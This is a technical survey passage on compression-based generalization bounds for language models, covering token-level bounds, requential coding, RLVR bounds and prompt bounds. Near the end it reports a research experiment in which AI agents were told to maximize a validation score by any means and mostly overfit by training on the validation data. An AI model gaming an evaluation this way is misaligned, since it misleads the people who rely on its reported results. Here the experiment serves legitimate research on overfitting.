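The left side of the token-level bound is an average loss over positions in the training text, not the loss on new text. At each position, the preceding tokens stay as they are in the training text, and only the next token is redrawn from its true distribution. The bound does not cover contexts absent from the training text, as Lotfi and colleagues note, and such contexts make up almost all of a new document.

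How much this quantity adds to the training loss depends on how predictable the text is. If a training document contains "The capital of France is", a redrawn next token will nearly always be "Paris" again, so the bounded loss at this position is essentially the training loss. After "She opened the door and", dozens of words could follow. A model that had only memorized the actual continuation would do badly there, because a low loss requires sensible probabilities for the other words that could have followed.

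Lotfi and colleagues argue that positions of the second kind are common. Using LLaMA2-7B as a stand-in for the true source of the text, they computed the entropy of the next token for contexts from Amber and found it high for many tokens. It fell on average as the context got longer but was as high after 768 tokens as after 128. The stand-in probably exaggerates the entropy, since an imperfect but calibrated model spreads its probabilities more widely than the true source does. Their main point still holds, because English often allows several continuations.

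A low token-level bound does not imply a low loss on new documents. One contrived counterexample adds a filter to the quantized GPT-2 that recognizes the first 20 tokens of every training document. A standard data structure called a Bloom filter can do this in about 10 bits per document, if it may wrongly accept 1% of other openings. The combined model predicts normally for the first 20 tokens of any document, then continues normally if the filter recognizes the opening and guesses at random otherwise. On training contexts it behaves exactly like GPT-2, so its bounded loss is the same. The filter takes roughly 80 million bits, which raises the token-level bound by only about a quarter of a bit if the network itself takes 2 bits per weight. On nearly all new documents, however, the model's predictions are useless after the twentieth token.

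The theorem allows such a model, although training would never produce it. The document-level bound rules it out, because with 8 million examples the filter alone would add more than 30 bits. The gain from counting tokens therefore comes partly from bounding an easier quantity.

In some applications, the easier quantity is the relevant one. Biologists who design antibodies often start from a known amino acid sequence and look for promising changes at particular positions, so the contexts are those in the data. Lotfi and colleagues computed token-level bounds for three models trained on about 908,000 families of human antibody sequences. With 29 possible tokens, random guessing gives a loss of 4.86 bits per token. The bounds were 1.62 bits for the model with 94 million weights, 2.06 for the one with 212 million and 2.41 for the one with 377 million, although all three had almost the same validation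 loss.

As evidence that the bounded quantity matters for ordinary text, they estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, by drawing the next tokens from LLaMA2-7B. The estimates had a 97.9% correlation with the models' average accuracy on other language tasks and a 99.1% correlation with their perplexity, a measure of loss on other texts. But the four models improve steadily with size, so nearly any measure that also changes steadily with size would correlate this well.

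For three sizes of GPT-2 trained with SubLoRA, the bounds themselves also had a correlation of about 99% with performance on the same tasks. But for the ordinary GPT-2 models after quantization, the bounds get worse as the models get better at the tasks, rising from 7.61 bits at 124 million weights to 8.50 at 355 million and 10.47 at 774 million. Whether a bound predicts performance across sizes therefore depends on how the models are compressed.

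### LLaMA's unknown training data

Meta did not publish the LLaMA models' training data, so nobody outside the company knows how much of Amber it includes. Lotfi and colleagues note that the bounds are valid regardless. They are right, because the theorem holds for every model in the code, no matter how it was found. In the inequality, "training loss" means the loss on the text the analyst used to compute the bound.

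It is less clear what the bounds mean for generalization. Generalization is the step from training data to new data, and LLaMA's training data is not available. If a model had seen all of Amber, the 2.9 bits would be a true training loss, and the bound would limit how much of it came from memorization. If it had seen none of Amber, the 2.9 bits would already be a loss on new text, and the penalty for the length of the file would be unnecessary. A held-out bound from the same 10,000 tokens would then be around 3.1 bits instead of 4.28, provided that the tokens came from independent documents. The model had probably seen part of Amber, which includes Wikipedia, GitHub and large web crawls, all standard training sources for language models. The GPT-2 bounds have a milder form of the same problem, because OpenAI trained those models on its own collection of web pages, which OpenWebText only imitates.

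The LLaMA results therefore guarantee a level of performance on text like Amber's, but only for redrawn tokens. They do not measure how well LLaMA generalized from its own training set.

### Memorized sequences and patterned ones

Language models also memorize some of their training text, and Lotfi and colleagues tested whether compression affects memorized material differently from learned patterns. They generated 984 integer sequences from short arithmetic expressions, so a small program could produce each one, and made random sequences from the same integers for comparison. They trained one GPT-2 with 124 million weights on the patterned sequences and another on the random ones, for 1,000 passes through the data. Then they quantized both models more and more coarsely and measured how accurately each still predicted its own training sequences.

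The model trained on random sequences lost its accuracy much sooner. Lotfi and colleagues describe this as a difference between memorization and reasoning, and compare it with an earlier finding that shrinking a language model damages its recall of facts before its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. But their own experiment did not test recall of facts from pretraining, and continuing an arithmetic sequence is a small part of what people usually mean by reasoning.

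Counting bits explains the result for random labels on CIFAR-10, but it does not explain this one. The random sequences contain perhaps a few hundred thousand bits of information, and a network with 124 million weights has room for hundreds of times as much, even with only a few levels per weight. Lack of space therefore does not explain why the model lost the random sequences. More likely, it stored them in a way that depended on precise weights, while the patterned sequences allowed a solution that tolerates rounding. Arora and colleagues found a similar difference in image classifiers, where networks trained on true labels suppressed noise better than networks trained on random ones. In both cases, ordinary training on regular data produced weights that are easier to compress, although the training objective did not reward a short file.

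## Whether bounds improve as language models grow

The token-level bounds for quantized GPT-2 and LLaMA models got worse as the models got larger, although larger models predict text better. This is partly because the number of weights grew while the amount of text stayed the same. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so a fairer comparison increases both together.

### Twenty tokens per weight

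Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion weights, to find the best balance. They concluded that the number of tokens should double whenever the number of weights doubles. They then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which has four times as many weights and was trained with the same amount of computation. Researchers call training at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight compute-optimal.

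The figure of 20 tokens per weight is approximate. One of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used implied about 70. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues traced the discrepancy to an optimizer that had stopped too early, and their corrected fit agrees with 20. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that losses on the Pile, a text collection, hardly changed between 20 and 40 tokens per weight. Many developers train far beyond the optimum because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. For example, LLaMA-3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

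For a bound, the important point is that the ratio stays fixed. If the model's file takes b bits per weight, then at 20 tokens per weight the code length per training token is

C = b ln 2 / 20 nats

at every model size, apart from a negligible term for the confidence level. The bound on the generalization gap can then improve with size only if larger models need fewer bits per weight or if something else in the penalty shrinks.

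### A penalty that uses the variance

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, looked for both kinds of improvement, starting with the inequality. The token-level bound of Lotfi and colleagues relies on Azuma's inequality, which allows for the full range of possible losses at every position, and its penalty grows with √C. Most losses vary much less than that. Freedman's inequality gives a tighter bound when the variance is small, but its usual form requires the true variance, which is unknown for text. Finzi and colleagues proved a version that needs only measured quantities.

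At each position, the entropy of the model's predictions is the average loss it would have if its probabilities were correct. Let A be this entropy minus the actual loss, divided by Δ, where Δ is a limit on how far the loss can exceed the entropy. A is then never below −1. Let a be the true average of A given the preceding text. For any s between 0 and 1, the ratio (1 + sA)/exp(sa) has an expected value of at most 1, because 1 + x never exceeds exp(x). The product of these ratios over all D positions also has an expected value of at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives, for one model fixed in advance,

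average expected loss − average training loss ≤ (Δ/s) × ( ln(1/δ)/D + average of v(sA) )

where v(x) = x − ln(1 + x). For small x this is close to x²/2, so the average of v(sA) is a measured stand-in for a variance. Dividing δ among the models according to their code lengths, as in the earlier bounds, replaces ln(1/δ)/D with C. The best value of s depends on the data, but a union bound over a grid of 1,000 values adds only 7 nats to a code of millions.

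When s is close to 1, the main part of the penalty is ΔC, which is proportional to C itself. Since C is well below 1, this is much smaller than a multiple of √C. The complete bound adds four terms to the training loss of the original model:

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization error

The left side is the quantized model's loss after prediction smoothing, on redrawn next tokens, as in the earlier token-level bounds. In the first term, V is the vocabulary size, so ln V is the loss from guessing uniformly. In the second term, Σ summarizes the measured variation of the loss. The third term accounts for the smoothing. If the smoothing fraction α is about equal to C, the total increase beyond C ln V stays below √(2C). The last term is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights.

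Finzi and colleagues give an example with 3 bits per weight. At 20 tokens per weight, C is 0.104 nats. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the first term is 1.13 nats and the smoothing term is 0.46. They put the total gap at about 1.8 nats per token, which leaves about 0.2 for the other two terms. Uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats per token, so the bound is nonvacuous for any model with a reasonable training loss.

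The table shows how the two terms that depend only on C and V change with the number of bits per weight. The last column is the penalty from Azuma's inequality with 10% smoothing.

| Bits per weight | C (nats per token) | C ln V | √(2C) | Sum of the two | Azuma penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.139 | 1.50 | 0.53 | 2.03 | 3.43 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 1.13 | 0.46 | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 1.71 |

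### Which terms shrink

Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the Pile. Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can examine each model at the point where it had trained on about 20 tokens per weight. Finzi and colleagues quantized the models with GPTQ, which rounds some weights and adjusts the others to compensate. The variation of the loss and the quantization error fell as the models got larger, and the bound on the gap fell with them.

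The experiments left out the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion weights. The next largest has 6.9 billion. A trend with size is easiest to refute with the largest models, so the omission somewhat weakens the evidence.

C ln V and √(2C) do not shrink when the bits per weight and the tokens per weight stay the same. In the example they make up about 1.6 of the 1.8 nats. Larger models could remove only part of the remaining 0.2, because Σ levels off at a constant instead of falling to zero. With a fixed number of bits per weight, the bound therefore improves with model size but soon levels off.

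Training for longer lowers the floor even if the model is no simpler, as it did for the earlier LLaMA bounds. At LLaMA-3 8B's 1,900 tokens per weight, the two terms total only 0.18 nats even when the model is stored at 16 bits per weight. The compute-optimal case is more informative because its penalty depends on how much the model can be compressed.

### Estimating information from the loss curve

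The size of a quantized file may greatly overstate how much a model has learned. A billion-weight network trained on three sentences contains almost no information beyond its random initialization and those sentences, yet its weights would still fill a large file. Sending the three sentences and letting the receiver repeat the training would take far fewer bits.

Prequential coding uses this idea. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure. The sender encodes the first batch of data with the network's current predictions, using log₂(1/p) bits for each token that had probability p. The receiver decodes the batch, and both train their copies of the network on it. They repeat this until the data run out. The receiver ends up with all the data and the trained network, although the sender never transmitted a weight. The total code length is the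 area under the training loss curve, provided that the loss on each batch is measured before the network trains on it.

Prequential coding works well when the data have little randomness. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier used it to encode the MNIST labels, given the images, in 4,100 bits, about 2% of their uncompressed length. Text is harder because even a perfect model can't predict it exactly. If a model with 100 million weights trains on 2 billion tokens at an average loss of 4 bits per token, the prequential code takes 8 billion bits. That is 80 bits per weight, compared with 32 for the uncompressed model file. Most of those bits specify the particular words in the text, and the total keeps growing even after the model stops learning.

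The usual remedy is to subtract the length of the data under the final model:

information in the model ≈ Σ [ log₂(1/p at the time) − log₂(1/p under the final model) ]

This is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The area is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for data with a trivial pattern, because the loss falls at once. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same estimate.

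The formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted gives estimates for larger models. In their fit, limited data adds 2085/D^0.366 nats to the loss. The part of the loss due to the model's size stays constant during training, so it cancels in the subtraction. The remaining area is proportional to D^0.634, so doubling both the model and the data multiplies the estimate by only 1.55. For compute-optimal models, the estimate is about 5.9 bits per weight at 1 billion weights, 2.0 bits at 20 billion and 1.3 bits at 70 billion. These values are rough, since the standard error of the constant 2085 is more than half its value, and a formula fitted to finished models may not describe the course of a single run.

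Finzi and colleagues used the subtraction to explain why larger models tolerate quantization better. As a model grows, the information it absorbs increases more slowly than its capacity to store it, so a larger share of each weight is unused. They wrote in one place that the estimate becomes shorter than a quantized file above about 20 billion weights, and in another that this happens above about 30 billion. They also extrapolated from the trend that the gap would vanish as models grow.

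But the subtraction does not give a valid code, because a receiver would need the data to reconstruct the network, so a bound cannot use it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the difference isn't a safe estimate either. The subtraction relies on an identity for shortest programs: the information in the model equals the information in the model and data together minus the information in the data given the model. The measured lengths are only upper limits on the last two quantities. If the second length is too high, the subtraction removes too much, and the result can be lower than the true value. Yang and colleagues prove a relation between this difference and a model's description length, but only for models that fit their training data almost perfectly, which language models usually do not.

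### Sending only the selections

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) keep the advantage of prequential coding without encoding the training text. A network would usually learn just as well from another random batch of text from the same source, and specifying "some random batch" takes far fewer bits than specifying a particular one.

For example, suppose a student network gives equal probability to 1,024 possible tokens, while a better teacher network gives equal probability to only 256 of them. Sending a token drawn from the teacher's distribution directly takes 8 bits. But the sender and receiver can use a shared random seed to generate the same numbered list of draws from the student. The sender finds the first draw that is among the teacher's 256 tokens and sends only its position in the list. This position is 4 on average, so sending it takes about 2 bits plus some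 overhead. The receiver looks up that position and gets a token distributed exactly as if the teacher had generated it.

Two bits is also the KL divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's. In general, this technique, called relative entropy coding, takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits. When the two networks agree, the divergence is zero and the sender can use the first draw, however unpredictable the text is. As in the bits-back argument, the technique saves bits because the receiver can get any of many equally good samples.

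In requential coding, the student generates numbered candidates for its next training batch. The sender uses the teacher to select one and transmits its number. The sender and receiver both train their copies of the student on the selected batch, then repeat with the updated student. The receiver never needs the teacher or any real text. The teacher usually has the same architecture and starting weights as the student and trains on real data, so its predictions stay close to the student's but are slightly better. The code length is nearly the sum of the divergences between teacher and student over all the steps. Each message's overhead is at most about 5 bits plus twice the logarithm of the divergence, which is negligible because one message covers hundreds of thousands of tokens.

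Qiu and colleagues shortened the code further with two changes to the teacher. First, they generated the batches from a running average of the teacher's weights, which removes random fluctuations that the student would otherwise have to follow. Second, they occasionally paused the student, reset the teacher to the student's weights, and trained the teacher on real data until it recovered its earlier loss. This keeps the teacher as good as before but brings it closer to the student. The extra training uses more real text but adds no bits to the code, because no messages are sent while the student is paused.

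The code meets the requirements of the compression bound. The sender and receiver agree in advance on the starting weights, training procedure, seed and number of steps, and the student gets information about the real data only through the messages. The bound uses the student's loss on the real training text, not on the text it generated.

### Codes for larger models

Qiu and colleagues first compared the methods on networks with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens. They used OpenWebText split into characters, FineWeb (a public collection of web pages) with GPT-2's tokenizer, and the pixels of CIFAR-5M, a large set of generated images resembling CIFAR-10. The requential code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per training token than the prequential code. It was shorter than a file with 4 bits per weight on all three datasets, and even than the subtraction estimate. For compute-optimal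 language models, it used about 1 bit per weight.

They then varied model size, from 1.7 million to 247 million weights on OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M and from 14 million to 1 billion on FineWeb. For each dataset, they found how long a code each larger model needed to match the final loss of the smallest model in the comparison. The code got shorter as the number of weights grew by a factor of about 100, and for the larger models it fell well below 1 bit per weight. A method that stores every weight separately could not produce this result, because it would need at least 1 bit for each.

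This is probably because larger models learn more from each example. They reach a given loss after fewer steps, so the sender transmits fewer corrections. Averaging the predictions of several networks had a similar effect. An ensemble of eight networks with 77 million weights each had a shorter code than a single network at the same loss, despite having eight times as many weights.

These comparisons hold the loss constant. A large model trained to its own compute-optimal point has a longer code than a small one, but the code grows more slowly than the number of weights. Decoding a larger model also takes more computation, because the receiver has to repeat its training. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this extra computation explains part of the improvement, and suggest that using a large model to encode a small one's training data might shorten the small one's code too.

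### Bounds that tighten with size

Qiu and colleagues computed their bounds by using the requential code length in the theorem of Finzi and colleagues. They compared these bounds with those from an idealized quantization that stores each weight in 4 bits without increasing the loss, which no real method achieves.

When all the models train on the same 2 billion characters of OpenWebText, the bound on the loss falls from 1.51 nats per character for the model with 1.7 million weights to 1.38 for the one with 247 million. Quantization can't produce this improvement. At 4 bits per weight, the two terms that depend only on C and V would alone add up to about 2.4 nats for the larger model, because its file would be large compared with the data.

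When the data grow with the model, at 20 tokens per weight, the requential bound again improves with size and is tighter than the one from idealized quantization. On character-level OpenWebText, the certified gap falls to 0.26 nats at 247 million weights. The formula implies that this model's code takes less than half a bit per weight.

The gap of 0.26 is per character and the gap of 1.8 is per token, so they don't show that the gap has shrunk by a factor of seven. A GPT-2 token covers four or five characters of ordinary English, so 0.26 nats per character is more than 1 nat for the same amount of text. The vocabularies also differ. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters gives a loss of 4.6 nats per character, whereas guessing uniformly among GPT-2's tokens gives 10.8 nats per token, or about 2.4 per character. The amounts of training text differ too, since 20 characters per weight is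 much less text than 20 tokens per weight. The best ratio of text to weights may itself depend on the tokenizer. According to a summary by arxiviq, Limisiewicz and colleagues trained nearly 1,300 models for *Compute Optimal Tokenization* and concluded that the rule of 20 is a product of particular tokenizers.

The table of penalties allows a fairer comparison. With GPT-2's tokenizer and 20 tokens per weight, going from 4 bits per weight to 1 lowers the sum of the two main terms from 2.03 to 0.64 nats. This improvement comes entirely from describing the model in fewer bits.

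Whether the gap will keep shrinking is less certain. Qiu and colleagues found that the code length per weight falls as a power of model size, but they fitted this power law to their five largest models and excluded the smallest. If the law holds, C approaches zero and the certified gap vanishes. This is an extrapolation, since their largest model has about 1 billion weights, far fewer than the models most people use. The gap would also shrink more slowly than C, because the terms with √C dominate once C is small, and halving them requires a code one-quarter as long per token.

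When a language model is trained in a single pass through the data, every batch is new to it, so the training curve already shows how well it predicts new text without these bounds. The bounds are interesting because they derive a small generalization gap from the trained model's description length, and because that length changes in a way that tightens the bounds as models grow. Bounds from quantization at a fixed number of bits did not tighten with model size in this way.

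### Repeated data

A small gap is easier to achieve when each token appears only once, so Qiu and colleagues also trained a model for several passes through the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the penalty rose faster, so the bound was lowest after about one pass. The bound therefore predicts that training and test loss will gradually separate as the model memorizes the text. The length of a quantized file would not reveal this, because it is the same after one pass as after ten.

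Part of this prediction follows from the method, however. The requential code grows with every step, while the number of distinct tokens in the denominator stays at 100 million. The penalty therefore has to rise with further passes, even if the model learns something useful from them. Qiu and colleagues point out a related weakness, which is that the code keeps the bits for anything the network learns early and later forgets. The experiment shows that the bound moves in the right direction when data is repeated, but it is weak evidence about how many passes a model can make before its test loss gets worse.

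### Simplicity for a limited learner

The same measurements can compare datasets. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues consider programs that run within a time limit and can be used to encode a dataset. They choose the program that minimizes the combined length of the program and the encoded data, and define the dataset's epiplexity as the length of that program. The length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the information that looks random to a learner with that much computing power. They estimated both for text, chess games and CIFAR-5M images. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest, and more than 99% of the information in the images was random detail. With the requential code, Qiu and colleagues found almost no learnable structure in random or purely repetitive strings.

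The time limit distinguishes epiplexity from the universal prior, which depends only on a program's length. A very short program can produce the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, but no learner with realistic resources can discover that program, so the output is pure noise to such a learner.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the state of a row of cells after many applications of a simple rule. The shortest description is the rule itself, applied repeatedly, but this takes many steps of computation. Networks that had to predict the final state directly instead learned longer and longer descriptions as their computing budget grew, probably by recognizing patterns that move and collide. Above a certain budget, a version that worked through the intermediate states did better, and the estimated length of the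 description dropped abruptly. The researchers think this version had learned the simple rule.

This qualifies the Occam account's first claim, about short descriptions. A network may find the shortest description it has enough computation to run, even though a much shorter one exists. It also counts against a simple reading of the second claim, because a Bayesian with the universal prior would strongly favor the short rule at any computation budget, whereas the networks favored it only when they had enough computation to use it.

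### The student and its teacher

The requential code is the best evidence so far that large language models have short descriptions, but it describes the student model, not the teacher. The student learned from text that the teacher had, in effect, written. Applying the method to a model trained in the usual way, such as Pythia, would require training a student to imitate it, and the bound would cover only the student. With quantization, the bound also covers only the altered model, but the method works on any trained model and usually changes it less. Still, Qiu and colleagues report students whose losses closely follow their teachers', so the models their bounds cover are far closer to ordinary ones than the GPT-2 that SubLoRA produced, which generated ungrammatical text.

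Nobody has transmitted one of these large models with the full code. Doing so is impossible in practice at this batch size, because finding a suitable candidate takes about 2^KL attempts, where KL is the divergence in bits. At 1 bit per weight and 20 tokens per weight, a batch of 524,288 tokens has a divergence of about 26,000 bits. The sender could instead divide the batch into blocks of 200 tokens, each with a divergence of 10 bits. That would require about 1,000 attempts per block and some 700 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the overhead would more than double the length of the code.

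A bound requires only that the code exists, so Qiu and colleagues calculated its length without searching for candidates. They drew the student's training batches directly from the teacher and added up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. The bound strictly applies to the student that the full procedure would have produced, which follows the same probability distribution as the student they measured. The actual message length also varies by chance, but they estimate that for a model with 100 million weights, this adds less than 1% with 99% probability.

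The code also measures something narrower than simplicity in general. A network has a short code if one training procedure, starting from one set of random weights, can reach it with few corrections. Adding the length of a program for the procedure gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest program for the network, so the code does bear on the universal prior. But it does not explain why a transformer needs so few corrections to learn English, or why the number of corrections per weight should fall as the model grows. Qiu and colleagues obtained the rate of that fall by fitting a line to five models, and no theory yet predicts it from the properties of text or of gradient descent.

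## Small updates to a pretrained model

A code for a whole language model has to describe everything the model learned, from spelling to facts. But much current training only adjusts a pretrained model for a new task. If the pretrained model is fixed before the new data arrive, the code needs to describe only the change, as it did for Lotfi and colleagues' image classifiers that started from ImageNet weights. The code shrinks far more for language models, because a change of a few hundred bytes can be enough to adapt them.

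Suppose the new training set has 500,000 problems and the largest acceptable penalty is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The basic compression bound then requires L ln 2 / 1,000,000 to be at most 0.01, so the encoded change can be at most about 14,400 bits, or 1.8 kB, long. Storing all the weights of a 4-billion-weight model at 4 bits each would give a penalty of about 105.

### Answers that a program can check

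In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes answers like the correct ones more probable. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gave the first nonvacuous bounds for this kind of training in models with billions of weights. The bounds are lower limits on accuracy instead of upper limits on error.

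The usual proof requires each model to have a fixed result on each example. A language model picks its tokens at random, so it may solve a problem once and fail the next time. Zhu and colleagues moved the randomness out of the model with the Gumbel-max trick. At each step, the model gives every token a score (the logarithm of its probability, up to a constant). The trick adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its original probability. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, the first token's score is 0.85 higher, and the added noise reverses their order 30% of the time.

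The noise has the same distribution for every model, so the analyst can imagine drawing it in advance along with the prompts. Given the prompt and the noise, the model's answer is fully determined, and the union bound over models works as before. Zhu and colleagues applied it twice. The first application covers the difference between the m training prompts and new prompts. The second covers the error from estimating the model's accuracy on each prompt from only n answers. A third term allows for testing the finished model on a random sample of m₀ training prompts instead of all of them:

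accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)) / 2m ) − √( ln(3/δ) / 2m₀ )

Here C is the length, in bits, of the change. With n = 64, the second application increases the penalty from the first by one-eighth. An analyst could avoid this increase by treating a prompt and its 64 noise samples as a single example and applying the bound once.

### From a large teacher to a small file

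The theorem doesn't limit how training finds the final model, so Zhu and colleagues could use any amount of capacity during the search. They first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, using ordinary low-rank adaptation with rank 64. They then trained a much more restricted student by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities provide a correction at every token. This gives the student much more information than a single right-or-wrong mark for each answer.

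The student's restriction is TinyLoRA, a method from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. It changes a weight matrix W to

W + UΣ (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W that keeps its most important directions, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u. The receiver can compute U, Σ and V from the pretrained model and regenerate the P matrices from a seed, so none of them adds to the file.

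Zhu and colleagues used 16 numbers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in all. After training, they rounded each number to one of five levels and compressed the result with an arithmetic code. Storing the five levels takes 80 bits. They chose the number of levels from ten options to get the best bound, and recording that choice takes another 4 bits. For programming and general knowledge, more than 80% of the numbers were rounded to the same level near zero, which made those files especially short.

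The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion weights. The formula gives the penalties below at 95% confidence with 4,096 sampled prompts.

| Domain | Training prompts | File (bits) | Penalty for file length (points) | Total penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
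| Database queries (SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

Every student's file was smaller than a kilobyte. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy and within 6 to 11 points of the student's accuracy on training prompts. The largest improvement was on SQL, where the base model got about 4% right and the guarantee for the student was about 56%. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and their files were on average about 15,000 times smaller than the teachers'. The guarantee doesn't cover the teachers.

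Both the teacher and TinyLoRA strengthen the bound. When Zhu and colleagues trained the TinyLoRA student directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, the bound fell by 15 points on average. When they replaced TinyLoRA with ordinary low-rank adaptation at rank 1, its smallest setting, the bound was vacuous at every level of rounding. Even with the smaller 2-billion-weight base model, rank 1 gave a guarantee only slightly better than guessing and lower than that model's accuracy before training. Their blog post, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, also reports that every variant collapsed when they rounded the numbers to 1 bit, while using too many rounding levels lengthened the file more than it helped accuracy.

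### A held-out test would do better

Zhu and colleagues propose these bounds as certificates for companies that train specialized models on their own data. A held-out test would serve that purpose better, even in their own experiments. The two training stages each ran for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so a student and its teacher together used at most 25,600 prompts, about 6% of the mathematics set and 1% of the SQL set. Testing the student on 4,096 of the unused prompts would give a penalty of 1.9 points by Hoeffding's inequality, or 2.8 points if the analyst also used the test to choose among 30 versions. The compression bound would still hold if training had used every prompt many times, but that advantage didn't matter in these runs because most prompts were unused.

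The bound also covers only new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. For other domains, Zhu and colleagues tested the finished students on labeled problems from the new domain, which gives a held-out bound with no penalty for file length. The mathematics student did well in every domain tested, and its guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge was 26 points above the base model's. The SQL student's guaranteed accuracy on mathematics was 4 points below the base model's.

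### Prompts as hypotheses

An even smaller change leaves the weights alone and adjusts only the text given to the model. In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied this for CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. The user writes a short description of each class, and CLIP classifies an image by picking the description that best matches it. Akinwande and colleagues built the descriptions one token at a time, always adding the token that most reduced the training error, to mimic an overeager engineer who tries every possible word.

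A prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, so it needs no quantization. The prior is LLaMA-7B, a language model that was not used for the classification. The code length of a prompt is the sum of log₂(1/p) over its tokens, where p is the probability LLaMA assigns to each token.

| Dataset | Training error | Test error | Bound, all tokens equally likely | Bound, language model as prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
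| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| ImageNet (handwritten prompts) | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

The best bound for an ImageNet classifier trained from scratch was 93.5%. The bounds with the language model imply that each class description takes about 21 bits, whereas ten tokens chosen uniformly from CLIP's vocabulary would take 156 bits.

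As expected with so few bits, the prompts could not memorize random labels. When Akinwande and colleagues randomized a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, training and test accuracy fell together. But a model can generalize well without a short description. With 20 images per class, the prompts had a test error of 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and a bound of 63.4%, while a linear classifier on CLIP's image features had a test error of 3.8% and a bound of 259%.

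For smaller datasets, the prior needs to be more specific. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for a prompt that makes a language model detect hate speech, and the winning prompt was "Is this hate speech?" Their prior was a language model, and they gave it a sentence describing the task to make relevant prompts more probable. With 160 examples and 90% confidence, adding this sentence lowered the error bound on this binary task from 73% to 47%. Inverting the KL divergence with the same figures would lower these bounds to about 51% and 37%.

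### Research agents and reused validation sets

Short descriptions may also explain why researchers can reuse a validation set for years without badly overfitting to it. Someone who tries hundreds of models and keeps the best could end up with one that suits only the validation examples. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this explanation with AI agents, which, unlike people, can restart with no memory of earlier results.

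An explorer agent repeatedly changed a training program and saw each model's score on the validation set. A second agent condensed the explorer's best strategy into at most 32 tokens of shorthand, such as the number of layers, the optimizer and the batch size. A third agent, the reproducer, received this message and the training data, but not the validation data or the explorer's code. Across eight tasks, including image classification and language modeling, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 points where the explorer had improved. With an empty message, the reproducer only matched the explorer's first attempt.

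The reproducer's model depends on the validation set only through the message, so the number of possible messages limits the difference between the model's validation error and population risk. For 32-token messages and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limit is about 19 percentage points with 5,000 validation examples and 6 with 50,000 examples. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is loose because it treats every message as equally likely. They suggest using a language model as the prior, as Akinwande and colleagues did.

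They got tighter bounds by telling the explorer only whether each model beat the previous best. They allowed at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, counting the first attempt as an improvement. About 14 million possible histories can lead to the seventh improvement, so specifying one takes less than 24 bits. On the five classification tasks, this gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points around the validation accuracy, and the actual differences between validation and test accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points. The agents performed about as well as those that saw full scores. This guarantee covers the explorer's own models, whereas the one based on short messages covers only the reproducer's.

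Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the explanation fail by giving explorers direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate test data. Reproducers with 128-token messages failed to match the explorer at each of these 38 points, but at only six of the other 64. This is good evidence that compression removes gross overfitting. It is weaker evidence about subtle overfitting, because these explorers usually simply trained on the validation data.

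The bounds hold for a fixed training set, so they apply equally to a network that has memorized it. They explain why the search did not overfit the validation set, but not why a network trained on one set of images does well on another.

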